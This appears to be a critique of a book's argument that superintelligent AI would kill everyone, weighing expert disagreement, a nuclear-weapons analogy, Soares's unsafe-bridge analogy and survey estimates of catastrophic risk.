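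The argument is right that disagreement among experts is not evidence of safety. If half of a hospital's doctors think a drug is deadly and half think it is harmless, a patient shouldn't conclude that it is safe. Even according to the page, though, disagreement does not prove the book's thesis that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

The page's comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. It claims that practically all the scientists who built the first atomic bomb would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic. That claim is about the effects of a war, but the likelihood of one was a political question that knowing how to build a bomb did not settle. Estimates of AI risk also depend partly on politics, so experts who agree about how AI systems work can still give very different estimates.

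If the field is immature, that is also a reason to trust the worried experts less. Someone who doesn't understand how AI systems work is in a poor position to put the danger at 90%, or to be sure that it is close to zero.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, Soares also describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. His argument doesn't depend on which side is right, because nobody would drive over a bridge with even a 2% chance of collapse. But it assumes that both sides put the danger at 2% or more. LeCun puts it lower, as did the quarter of respondents to AI Impacts' fourth survey who answered 1% or less.
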